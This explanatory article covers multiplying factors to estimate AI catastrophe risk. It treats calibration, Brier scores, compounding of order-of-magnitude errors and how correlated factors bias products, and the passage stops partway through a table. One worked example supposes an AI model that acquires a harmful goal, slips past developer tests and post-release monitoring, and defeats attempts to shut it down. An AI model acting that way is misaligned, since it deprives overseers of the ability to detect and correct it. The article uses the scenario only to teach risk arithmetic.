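# Multiplying factors to estimate AI risk: calibration, compounding error and correlated factors

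## Breaking an AI probability into factors, and what calibrated means

Decomposition means splitting a hard estimate into factors, estimating each one separately and then combining them, usually by multiplication. Forecasters use it when they want a probability for an event with no track record, such as people losing control of AI or an AI system helping someone to kill thousands. They can't calculate the probability of such events from past frequency. The simplest alternative is a direct estimate, a single probability for the whole event, but direct estimates of AI catastrophe differ enormously.

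A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The middle 90% of the 1,321 who answered ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. The middle 90% of the models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10.0%.

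The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. Kauk writes that their answers "are not independent judgments" and probably echo the training data, which include published polls of experts. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Human forecasters still disagree about the risk after debating it. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists debate superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and after four months neither side had changed the other's views much.

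Splitting the estimate into factors at least shows where people disagree. Two forecasters with estimates of 1% and 30% may differ on only one factor. It is harder to tell whether their final numbers are trustworthy, because that depends on whether the multiplication is valid, the result is unbiased and the forecasters are calibrated. An estimate can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

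### The chain rule

The everyday form of the method is Fermi estimation, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for good rough answers from almost no data. To estimate how many hairdressers work in a town of 100,000 people, for example, we can suppose that each resident has six haircuts a year, or 600,000 in total. A hairdresser who does ten a day on 240 days a year does 2,400, so the town has work for about 250 hairdressers. Each of these inputs may be wrong, but each is easier to guess than the answer, and a reader who thinks six haircuts is too many can change that number and recalculate.

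Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply the same idea to AI. They borrow from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could end in, say, damage to a reactor core, and put a number on each. Their simplified formula for misuse has three factors:

P(harm by this route) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

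The vertical bar means "given that". P(B|A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B in those cases where A has happened. The formula is an instance of the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

(The last factor of the misuse formula leaves out "exists" only because nobody can misuse a capability that does not exist.)

An example with 1,000 equally likely futures shows why the rule is exact. The capability exists in 500 of them. Somebody misuses it in 200 of those 500, and harm follows in 100 of those 200. The factors are 500/1,000, 200/500 and 100/200. Multiplying them cancels the 500s and 200s and leaves 100/1,000, or 10%. The cancelling works for any counts, as long as none of the conditions is impossible. It works whether or not one step makes the next more likely.

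Multiplying *unconditional* probabilities generally gives the right answer only if the steps are independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one would not change the probabilities of the others. In the same 1,000 futures, the unconditional probability of misuse is 200/1,000, or 0.2, and that of harm by this route is 0.1. A forecaster who multiplies 0.5 by 0.2 by 0.1 gets 1%, a tenth of the right answer, because the product counts the chance that the capability exists three times and the chance that it is then misused twice. If one step makes another less likely, as when early misuse provokes a crackdown, the unconditional product may be too high.

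The chain rule is not in dispute, but a critic can reasonably doubt whether people supply the numbers it requires. To estimate the third factor, a forecaster has to suppose that the capability exists and that somebody is already misusing it, then consider what else would be true. In that world, AI is probably more capable than the forecaster expects, and the safeguards have already failed once. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider such dependencies between steps, and also how often the opportunity for each step arises. An assessor who skips this will use the wrong numbers even though the formula is correct. The same is true of longer chains, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI.

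### Probabilities, quantities and distributions

All three factors in the misuse formula are probabilities, so none can exceed 1. Many AI risk models also include quantities that can. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build their models from the number of people or groups who might attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

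Because a probability cannot exceed 1, there is a limit to how far a forecaster can underestimate it. Someone who puts a probability at 0.5 can be too low by a factor of two at most, while someone who guesses 50 attempts a year could be too low by a factor of a thousand. Partly for this reason, Murray and colleagues expect that the quantities may be the first estimates worth improving. The limit helps less when the estimated probability is small, and a forecaster who says 0.001 has nearly as much room to be wrong as one who is guessing the number of attempts.

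If one of the factors is a quantity, such as a number of attempts, the product is also no longer a probability. Two hundred attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, give an expected four successes a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

Any factor can enter the calculation as a point estimate, which is a single best number, or as a distribution, which spreads the forecaster's belief over a range of values with more weight on the more likely ones. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. They fit curves to the answers, then repeatedly draw random values from the curves and run the model on each draw, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a distribution over levels of risk.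 Wisakanto and colleagues instead have assessors choose among coarse bands that step down by orders of magnitude, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 at the top to less than one in a trillion at the bottom. They do this because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would suggest precision that nobody has.

"Best guess" is ambiguous because it can refer to the median, the mean or the mode of a distribution. Suppose five experts estimate attempts per year at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100. The median, the value with as many answers above it as below, is 5. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 25.6, mostly because one expert said 100. Kauk's figures for the AI researchers show a similar gap, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a journalist could correctly report either "researchers say 5%" or "researchers say 16%". Murray and colleagues use "best guess" to mean the mode, which is the single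 most likely value.

Covariance measures whether two factors tend to be high together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For example, in one of two equally likely cases, 10 people each make one attempt and 10% succeed. In the other, AI helps attackers more, so 50 people each make one attempt and 30% succeed. The first case yields 1 success and the second 15, an average of 8. The average number of people is 30 and the average success rate is 20%, which multiply to 6, so the covariance is 8 − 6 = 2. If the 10 people had the 30% success rate and the 50 people had the 10% rate, the average number of successes would fall to 4 and the covariance would be 4 − 6 = −2.

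Murray and colleagues note that their model leaves out the covariance between the two factors in this example, although one would expect more people to try when the odds of success are better. How capable AI turns out to be affects several factors at once, so a forecaster who multiplies their separate averages misses the effect of their varying together.

### Calibration and the Brier score

This arithmetic helps only if the probabilities that go in are good, and calibration is the usual test of whether they are. A person is calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and so on. To check this, a researcher collects many forecasts, groups those with similar probabilities, and compares each group's average forecast with the share of its events that happened.

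Checking calibration requires a large group of forecasts. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) point out that one false proposition doesn't show that giving it a probability of 0.7 was wrong, but someone who gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 are true, is clearly miscalibrated. They reviewed the experiments up to that time and found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and most other people were overconfident. People did worse when they gave ranges. Ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time. This is a reason to suspect that the distributions in an AI risk model are too narrow, even when they come from experts who were questioned carefully.

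*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the standard score for probability forecasts. For yes-or-no events, the score is usually the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

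The Brier score measures more than calibration. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who knows only the base rate can say 30% every time and be perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.21. A second forecaster gives 50% to 50 of the events, 25 of which happen, and 10% to the other 50, 5 of which happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she gets a better (lower) score of 0.17. The difference of 0.04 comes from what Lichtenstein and colleagues, following the meteorologist Allan Murphy, call resolution, the ability to sort likelier events from less likely ones.

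### When the event happens once or never

Forecasts of AI catastrophe can be checked against one outcome at most. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 1% chance by 2100 and another gives it 10%, and 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, both excellent. The first had given 99% to what happened and the second 90%, so the outcome favours the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. It can't show whether either forecaster is well calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Some evidence is available sooner, but all of it is indirect.

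Some steps resolve early, such as the first factor of the misuse formula, where the capability either appears by a given date or does not. Forecasters have a record on such questions. The debate between specialists and superforecasters was part of a 2022 tournament with 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%.

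Those four misses may be closer to one, because a forecaster who underestimates how fast AI in general will advance will be wrong on every benchmark together. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who do not learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard those events as independent. Benchmarks that share a cause don't fit that condition well. The early results also didn't help identify whose long-run forecasts to believe, since the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations near zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. Later factors are even harder to score, because a forecast of harm given misuse can be scored only if the misuse happens.

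Researchers can also test the method on questions with known answers. They can ask people to break questions about populations or production figures into factors, estimate each factor and multiply, then compare the products with the true figures and with other people's direct estimates. How well the results apply to AI depends on how closely the test questions resemble the real one, and questions with known answers seldom depend on a single unknown such as the pace of AI progress.

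A forecaster's product can also be compared with the same person's direct estimate of the event. Someone who gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 for the factors in the misuse formula implies a probability of 10%. If their direct estimate is 2%, at least one of the numbers has to change, and reviewing the factors may show which. Agreement is less informative, because people remember their earlier answers and can adjust the factors until the product matches.

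In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose scoring skilled forecasters on how well they predict the median answer of another skilled team. This gives feedback within days on questions that will not resolve for decades. They say such scores are imperfect proxies that need testing against logical coherence and real outcomes. They are right to be cautious, because the language models in Kauk's sample, which mostly gave estimates close to 10%, would predict one another very well whether or not those estimates were accurate.

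## How order-of-magnitude errors combine in a product

A product of uncertain factors is usually more uncertain than any one of them. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how much people lose each year to scams that use AI to imitate a relative's voice. She guesses that 200 criminal groups run such scams, each group runs 10 campaigns a year, each campaign reaches 5,000 people, 2 in every 1,000 of them pay, and each victim loses $1,000. These invented numbers multiply to $20 million. She is 90% confident that each guess is right to within a factor of 3, so she thinks the number of groups is probably between 67 and 600, and the loss per victim between $333 and $3,000.

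If all five guesses were three times too low, the true losses would be 3⁵ = 243 times her estimate, or nearly $5 billion. How likely the errors are to all go in the same direction depends on whether they share a cause.

### Adding errors in log space

An order-of-magnitude error is the ratio of a guess to the true value, so multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If one guess is 3 times too high and another is 2 times too high, their product is 6 times too high. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A guess that is 3 times too high and one that is 3 times too low have log errors of equal size and opposite sign, so the errors cancel exactly if both guesses go into the same product.

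If eᵢ is the logarithm of the ratio of the i-th guess to its true value, the log error of the product is the sum e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. To find the spread of this sum, suppose that each log error averages zero and has the same variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean), and that every pair has the same correlation r. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and equals the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), so each pair has covariance r × s².

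The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair, for the same reason that (a + b)² contains 2ab. With n factors there are n variances and n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives

variance of the sum = n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s² = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the log errors follow a normal distribution, the width of a 90% range in log space is proportional to the square root of the variance. The log error of a product of five independent factors has 5 times the variance of one factor's, so the range is √5, or about 2.24, times as wide. The forecaster therefore knows the product to within a factor of 3 to the power 2.24, or about 12. The same calculation gives the following results for other correlations.

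| Correlation r | Variance of the sum | Product known to within | 90% range for the losses | How often a "factor of 12" range holds the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5s² | 12 | $1.7 million to $233 million | 90% |
| 0.2 | 9s² | 27 | $740,000 to $540 million | 78% |
| 0.5 | 15s² | 70 | $280,000 to $1.4 billion | 66% |
| 1 | 25s² | 243 | $82,000 to $4.9 billion | 54% |

The last column is about calibration. A forecaster who assumes independence will report a 90% range that extends a factor of 12 either way. If the true correlation is 0.5, such ranges contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time, even though her range for each factor was perfectly calibrated.

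The errors in the scam example probably share a cause. If voice imitation works better than she assumes, more groups will take it up, they will run more campaigns and more of the people they call will pay, so several of her guesses will be too low together. We can split each log error into a part due to this shared cause and a part specific to that factor, and let r be the shared part's fraction of the variance. The specific parts partly offset one another, so their contribution to the variance of the total log error grows in proportion to n. The shared part is added n times with the same sign, so its contribution grows with n². With five factors and r = 0.5, the shared part accounts for half the variance of each factor's log error but five-sixths of the variance of the product's. If ten estimates are each accurate to within a factor of 3, their product is accurate to within a factor of 32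 when the errors are independent, but only to within a factor of about 3,500 when r is 0.5.

Correlation can also be negative. The forecaster may have a fair idea of how many scam calls people receive in total, but not of how the calls divide into campaigns. If she guesses too many campaigns, she'll tend to guess too few people per campaign. If the correlation between those two errors is −0.5, she knows the product to within a factor of 3, as well as she knows either factor alone.

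In practice some factors are much less certain than others, and the least certain one tends to account for most of the product's uncertainty, because independent errors combine on a log scale by adding their squares. Suppose she knows the number of groups only to within a factor of 100 and each of the other four factors to within a factor of 3, with all the errors independent. She then knows the product to within a factor of about 164. Learning the other four factors exactly would only reduce that to 100, so she should spend her time on the number of groups.

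These calculations assume that the stated ranges are wide enough. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people's ranges are usually too narrow, and multiplying the factors compounds the error. If her factor-of-3 ranges should have been factor-of-5 ranges, the product is accurate to within a factor of about 37, not 12, even with independent errors.

### Whether errors cancel

People who teach Fermi estimation often say that the errors cancel. *10. Fermi Estimates* (2025), for example, says that the guesses will be wrong "in independent and different directions", and that with enough of them "on average those wrongnesses will approximately cancel out", leaving a startlingly good answer. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, traces the idea that errors in the parts compensate for one another to a 1975 paper by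 Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon.

Independent errors partly offset one another, which is why the answer in the scam example is good to within 12 rather than the worst case of 243. But the product is still less certain than any of the factors that went into it, each of which is good to within 3, and adding more factors of the same quality makes it worse. With twenty such independent factors, the product is good only to within about 136.

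The average log error per factor shrinks as the number of factors n grows, and for those twenty factors it corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.3. But the error in a product depends on the total log error, which grows with √n. The central limit theorem, which *10. Fermi Estimates* invokes, implies that the sum of many independent errors will be roughly normally distributed, but not that it will be small.

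Errors shrink when a forecaster averages several guesses at the same number. In *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates*, five guesses at a population range from 10 million to 35 million. Their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product, equivalent to averaging their logs) is 21 million, and the true figure is about 18 million. Taking the fifth root divides the total log error by five. Cho's own results also concern averages. He studied people who rate a job offer by scoring attributes such as pay and location, then adding the scores with weights that sum to 1. In his model, the variance of the overall rating usually falls as the number of attributes rises, though by less each time. With five equally weighted scores and independent errors, it falls to a fifth. These results don't apply to a product, because every factor counts at full weight in log space.

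Errors tend to cancel only if they are both independent and zero on average. Suppose the forecaster leans high, so that each of her five guesses is 1.5 times the true value. Because all the errors are in the same direction, none cancel, and the product is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, times too high. She estimates losses of $20 million when the true losses are $2.6 million. The lean would be hard to notice, since a 50% error is well inside every factor-of-3 range. If each guess also has the independent scatter from before, her 90% range for the product contains the true value only about 61% of the time.

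Errors in the same direction are quite plausible. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected people to guess too low when a number is very large and too high when it is very small, because they have no feel for such numbers and write down something that seems more reasonable. If so, every estimate in a chain of very small probabilities could be too high. MacGregor and Armstrong call positively correlated errors "explosive" and give the example of two 20% errors in the same direction, which combine into a 44% error.

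A shared bias in the factor estimates is closely related to correlation between their errors. If we know in advance that a forecaster guesses high, we can correct for it. If we know only that her errors will share a direction, but not which one, the best we can do is widen the range by the amount the variance formula gives.

### When splitting beats a direct estimate

If multiplying usually widens the range, the reason to split an estimate at all is that the parts may be so much easier to guess that the product still comes out ahead. Write d² for the variance of the log error of a direct estimate. Assuming that neither method leans one way, splitting reduces the error only if

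n × s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) < d²

Suppose the forecaster could guess the scam losses directly to within a factor of 30. Multiplying five independent factors would be more accurate, getting her to within a factor of 12. But if the errors in the five factors had a correlation of 0.5, multiplying them would get her only to within a factor of 70, which is much worse than the direct guess. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.23. For multiplying to beat the direct guess, she would have to know each factor to within about 2.4 if the correlation were 0.5, or to within about 4.6 if the errors were independent.

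MacGregor and Armstrong wrote that for splitting to help, the target should be hard to estimate, the parts should have smaller relative errors than the whole, and those errors should not be strongly and positively correlated. The inequality shows that splitting can increase the error even when each part is easier to estimate than the whole, as it does here at r = 0.5, although the multiplicative error in each of the five factors is a tenth of that in the whole.

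In MacGregor and Armstrong's own experiment, 280 people estimated quantities either directly or in parts. Splitting the estimate into parts narrowed the spread of answers for some quantities and widened it for others. For world wheat production, the upper quartile of the direct estimates was about 2,000 times the lower quartile, and splitting cut that ratio to about 8. For the number of Argentine immigrants to the United States each year, splitting raised the ratio from 10 to nearly 140. They explain that the parts of the immigration problem were no easier to guess than the whole, and that the errors in the parts were not independent.

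In a third problem from the same experiment, people estimated the number of car accidents in the United States each year. The quartiles were about 100,000 and 1.5 million for direct estimates, and 1.2 million and 63 million when the question was split into factors. The direct estimates agreed more closely, but the true number was 24.1 million, so at least three-quarters of them were far too low. The spread of estimates doesn't reflect an error they all share, so a fair comparison has to include each method's squared bias as well as its variance.

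The inequality also applies to every further split. Mosleh and Bier (1992) argue in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* that there is an optimum level of decomposition, and that missing it can cause significant inaccuracy. Suppose a forecaster knows a factor to within 3x and splits it in two. To keep the same accuracy, she has to know each piece to within about 2.2x if the new errors are independent, or about 1.7x if they are fully correlated. Past some level of detail, people no longer know more about the pieces than about the whole, and further splitting only adds error.

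### Random error in decomposed probabilities

Estimates of quantities such as the number of scam campaigns can be wrong by large ratios, so log space suits them. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) made a similar comparison between decomposed and direct estimates of probabilities. They modelled a stated probability as a person's underlying judgement plus random error, as psychologists do with test scores. They then derived the random error of a decomposed estimate from the properties of its components, and expressed it as a percentage change from the error of a direct estimate.

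Their decomposition isn't a chain. As Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, explain, it belongs to a family of methods that use the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

For instance, a forecaster might think that a new safety law has a 50% chance of passing this year, and that a serious accident has a 20% chance if it passes and a 60% chance if it does not. That makes 40% overall. Suppose each of her three judgements has an independent random error with variance σ², and so would her direct estimate. If the errors are small, the variance of the combined estimate is close to

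(0.6 − 0.2)² × σ² + 0.5² × σ² + 0.5² × σ² = 0.66σ²

Splitting the estimate into two cases reduces the typical error by about 19%. This is because the formula takes a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, which halves the error in each before adding them, and because an error in P(B) matters only to the extent that the two conditional probabilities differ.

The advantage disappears if the errors in the two conditional probabilities are perfectly correlated, perhaps because she misjudges how dangerous the technology is in both cases. The total then rises to 1.16σ², and the direct estimate is slightly better. Splitting can also do worse when the errors are independent. If B has a probability of 0.9, and the accident has a probability of 0.1 with the law and 0.9 without it, the total is 1.46σ². The choice of B therefore matters a good deal. Andradòttir and Bier (1998) modelled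 that choice in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*. They found that when the forecaster knows the probabilities of the conditioning events fairly precisely, the results closely resemble those for stratified sampling, where a pollster divides a population into groups and samples each one.

A chain has no weights to dampen the errors, but its factors are below 1, so whether the error grows can depend on how we measure it. Take two steps of 0.5, each with an independent standard error of 0.1. Their product is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.07. The error has fallen from 10 percentage points to about 7, but risen from 20% of the estimate to 28%. The Brier score penalises errors in percentage points, so a long chain of middling probabilities can score very well even if its relative error is large. That relative error matters to someone who multiplies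 the result by a billion deaths.

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher tested the weighted-average method on graduate business students. The students' decomposed answers to general knowledge questions were more reliable and more accurate than their direct answers. Reliability was measured by giving the same questionnaire twice, which detects random error because it changes between sittings, but misses systematic error because a student would repeat it both times. Kleinmuntz therefore set out to estimate the two kinds of error separately in *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*.

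Ríos Insua and colleagues report a much larger gain from decomposition. They simulated a defender who estimates the probability of an attack either directly or from estimates of the attacker's preferences and beliefs about success. The variance was about 0.056 for the direct estimate and about 0.00002 for the decomposed one. To vary less than the decomposed estimate, the direct estimate would have had to fall within about 0.01 of 0.5 every time.

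The two variances measure different things. The direct figure is the variance for a defender who knows almost nothing and might name any probability. The decomposed figure is almost exactly the sampling error of the simulation, which estimated a probability of two-thirds from 10,000 random draws and so has a variance of (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000, or 0.000022. Using a million draws would make it a hundred times smaller, even if the defender learned nothing about attackers. The paper's more modest conclusion, that a sufficiently precise direct estimate outperforms a decomposed one, follows from the break-even rule anyway.

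### Medians, means and the limit at 1

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Products of many independent factors tend towards a lognormal distribution, because their logarithms are sums of many independent terms. If the factors are independent and lognormal, the product is exactly lognormal.

For such factors the median of the product is the product of the medians. In log space each distribution is symmetrical, so its median and mean are equal, and the means add. If the forecaster's five guesses are medians, then $20 million is the median of her distribution for the losses, and she should think it equally likely that the true figure is higher or lower.

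The mean is higher than the median because converting back from logs stretches the upper half of the distribution more than the lower half. A factor that is three times its median adds twice the median, while one that is a third of its median takes away only two-thirds of it. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(v/2), where v is the variance of its natural logarithm. In the scam example, v is about 0.45 for each factor, so each mean is 1.25 times the median. For the product of five independent factors, v is about 2.23, and the mean is about 3 times the median, or $61 million. Correlation raises the mean further but does not change the median. A reader who wants a figure that is as likely to be too high as too low should use the median, $20 million, and a bank setting aside money for average losses should use the mean, $61 million.

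A product of probabilities can also be approximately lognormal, as long as each probability stays well below 1 or has a narrow range. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Expanded Fermi Solution for Risk Assessment* multiplies a number between 500 and 800 by six probabilities, drawing each at random from a range, and the products are approximately lognormal. In that example, the uncertain probabilities are fairly low, with ranges such as 0.2 to 0.7, and those near 1 hardly vary.

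The product of the medians can be far from the median of the product when a step is probably close to certain but might be very unlikely. Suppose that for each of five steps a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the right probability is 0.98 and a 20% chance that it is 0.1, independently of the others. The median for each step is 0.98, and the product of the medians is 0.90. But the chance that all five steps are at 0.98 is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. Otherwise at least one step is at 0.1, which keeps the product below 0.1 because the other probabilities cannot exceed 1. The median of the product is 0.09, a tenth of the product of the medians. The mean is 0.34, which is below the product of the medians, whereas for lognormal factors it would be above. A forecaster who has to state one probability for the whole event should give the mean.

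Log odds are a better scale for uncertainty about a probability that may be close to 1. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm of the odds has no upper or lower limit, so an error of a given size is always possible in both directions. For a probability of 0.9, a factor of 3 in the odds gives a range from 3 to 1 to 27 to 1, or probabilities from 0.75 to 0.96. A factor of 3 in the probability itself would give an upper limit of 2.7, which is impossible. For small probabilities the choice of scale hardly matters, because odds and probability are almost equal. For a probability of 0.01, a factor of 3 gives a range from 0.0034 to 0.029 if applied to the odds, and from 0.0033 to 0.03 if applied to the probability.

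However, log odds don't add along a chain. Two steps with odds of 9 to 1 have a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whereas multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1, or 0.99. The forecaster therefore has to express her uncertainty about each step in log odds, then convert every value back into a probability before multiplying. For five steps at 0.9, each within a factor of 3 in the odds and with fully correlated errors, the product has a median of 0.59 and a 90% range from 0.24 to 0.83. The median is 2.5 times the bottom of that range, and the top is only 1.4 times the median, while the range for five fully correlated quantities extended a factor of 243 either way.

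## Why correlated factors bias the product of best guesses

Correlation between factors widens the range around their product and also shifts the product's average. A forecaster can therefore state the right average for every factor, multiply correctly and still get a probability for the whole event that is several times too low. People usually explain this error by saying that the factors "are not independent", a phrase they use for two different problems.

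### Dependent events and shared uncertainty

Suppose a dangerous flaw in an AI model reaches the public only if both the developer's tests and an outside auditor miss it. We know from long records that each misses 20% of flaws. If the misses were independent, 4% of flaws would get past both. But the auditor starts from the developer's report and tends to look where the developer looked. She misses 60% of the flaws that the developer missed and 10% of the rest, so 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, get past both. Multiplying the two 20% rates gives too low an answer, even though both rates are known, because the auditor is more likely to miss a flaw that the developer missed.

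Now suppose the auditor works independently of the developer, but the model is of a new kind and there are no records. The developer and the auditor will each miss 5% of its flaws if they are easy to find and 35% if they are hard to find. In either case, whether one misses a flaw has no effect on whether the other does. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely expects each miss rate to be 20% on average, as before. But she should expect 6.25% of flaws to get past both, which is the average of 0.05² and 0.35², rather than the 4% she would get by multiplying the two average miss rates.

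In *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) study fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to calculate a system's chance of failure from the chances that its parts fail. They call a link between the events themselves "lower-level dependence" and a link between the uncertainties about their probabilities "upper-level dependence". They write that analysts generally assume there is no upper-level dependence, but in their calculations it could change the answer as much as correlation between the events did.

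### The covariance term

Let p and q be the chances of two steps, and write E[p] for the average of p over all the possibilities the forecaster has in mind, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If the steps don't affect each other once p and q are fixed, the probability that both happen is E[pq]. To compare this with E[p] × E[q], write each chance as its average plus a deviation, so that p = E[p] + a and q = E[q] + b. Multiplying out gives

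pq = E[p]E[q] + E[p]b + E[q]a + ab

The deviations a and b average zero, so the two middle terms vanish when we take the average of each side. The average of ab is the covariance of p and q, which leaves

E[pq] = E[p]E[q] + Cov(p, q)

In the new-model example, the deviations are either both −0.15 or both +0.15. Their product is 0.0225 in both cases, which is the 2.25-percentage-point gap between 4% and 6.25%. The identity holds for distributions of any shape.

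### Four steps in an easy or a hard world

Leaving out the covariance matters more in a longer chain. Suppose AI causes a disaster if a model acquires a harmful goal, its developer's tests miss it, monitoring after release also misses it, and attempts to shut the model down fail. All four steps depend on how hard advanced AI is to control, which nobody knows yet. Suppose also that each step has a probability of 0.1 if control is easy and 0.7 if it is hard, and that the two cases are equally likely. Within each case, the steps are independent.

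For each step, the forecaster averages 0.1 and 0.7 and answers 0.4. Multiplying her four answers gives 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The correct method is to multiply within each world and then average the results. The chain has a probability of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 in the easy world and 0.7⁴ = 0.2401 in the hard one. The average is 0.1201, or 12.0%, so her product is too low by a factor of 4.7.

A single coin toss decides whether all four steps take place in the easy world or the hard one, so the hard world applies to every step half the time. The 2.6% would be correct if each step had its own toss, in which case all four would fall in the hard world only one time in 16.

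The covariance identity extends to four factors by the same multiplying out. Every term with a single deviation averages to zero, and what remains is the product of the averages, six terms for pairs of factors, four for triples and one for all four together. In this example each deviation is −0.3 or +0.3. The average product of any two is therefore 0.09, which multiplies the averages of the other two factors, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The triples cancel, because −0.027 and +0.027 are equally likely. The four deviations together contribute 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so

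0.0256 + 6 × 0.16 × 0.09 + 0.0081 = 0.1201

The pairs alone add 8.6 percentage points, more than three times the product of the averages.

### Each step as evidence about the world

The chain rule is exact, so it also gives 12.0%, provided the forecaster treats each step that happens as evidence about which world she is in. The first step is seven times as likely in the hard world as in the easy one, so once it happens, the odds that she is in the hard world rise from 1:1 to 7:1. A second step raises them to 49:1 and a third to 343:1.

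| Step | Chance that the world is hard, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step | Probability of the chain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.400 | 40% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0.625 | 25% |
| 3 | 98% | 0.688 | 17.2% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.698 | 12.0% |

For the second step, for example, the probability is 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.625.

Ignoring shared uncertainty about the probabilities is therefore the same mistake as ignoring dependence between the events. A forecaster who considers the two worlds sees four probabilities that rise and fall together, and can correct the error by multiplying them within each world before averaging the products. If a forecaster doesn't know about the two worlds and only observes which steps happen, any two steps have a correlation of 0.375, and the correction is to condition each step on the ones before it. A forecaster should use only one of these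 corrections, because within the hard world the fourth step has a probability of 0.7 however many steps came before it.

The two problems still need different fixes. If the forecaster learned which world she was in, the four steps would no longer be dependent. But the auditor who reads the developer's report would keep missing the same flaws even if everyone knew every rate exactly.

A forecaster who uses the chain rule might still estimate P(third | first two) as 0.4, reasoning that the earlier steps don't cause the third and that its chance is 0.1 or 0.7 depending on the world. This estimate gives each world its initial 50% chance, but once the first two steps have happened, the easy world has a chance of only 2%.

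The extreme case of correlation is a jar of beans that are all the same colour, with four colours equally likely. If someone draws ten beans, the chance that all ten are white is 1/4, because if the first is white, the rest must be too. Multiplying together each bean's individual 1/4 chance of being white gives about one in a million. The correct factors are each bean's chance of being white given that the earlier ones were white, which is 1/4 for the first bean and 1 for each of the other nine. Drawing a white bean changes only what the person drawing knows about the other beans, not the beans themselves.

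*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar problem in a team's processing of a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly independent checks imported the same constants, so they could never disagree about a satellite's status code. Multiplying the two checks' chances of error, however small, would not have given the chance that both missed a mistake in those constants. The team found the errors on a second pass, partly by reading the catalogue's own definitions of the codes.

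### More factors, more uncertainty

The gap grows with the number of factors, because four factors form six pairs and eight form 28. It also grows with the uncertainty about each factor. In the table below, every factor has an average of 0.4, and all of them depend on which of two equally likely worlds is real. Each entry is the true probability divided by the product of the averages.

| Chance of each step in the two worlds | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
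|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
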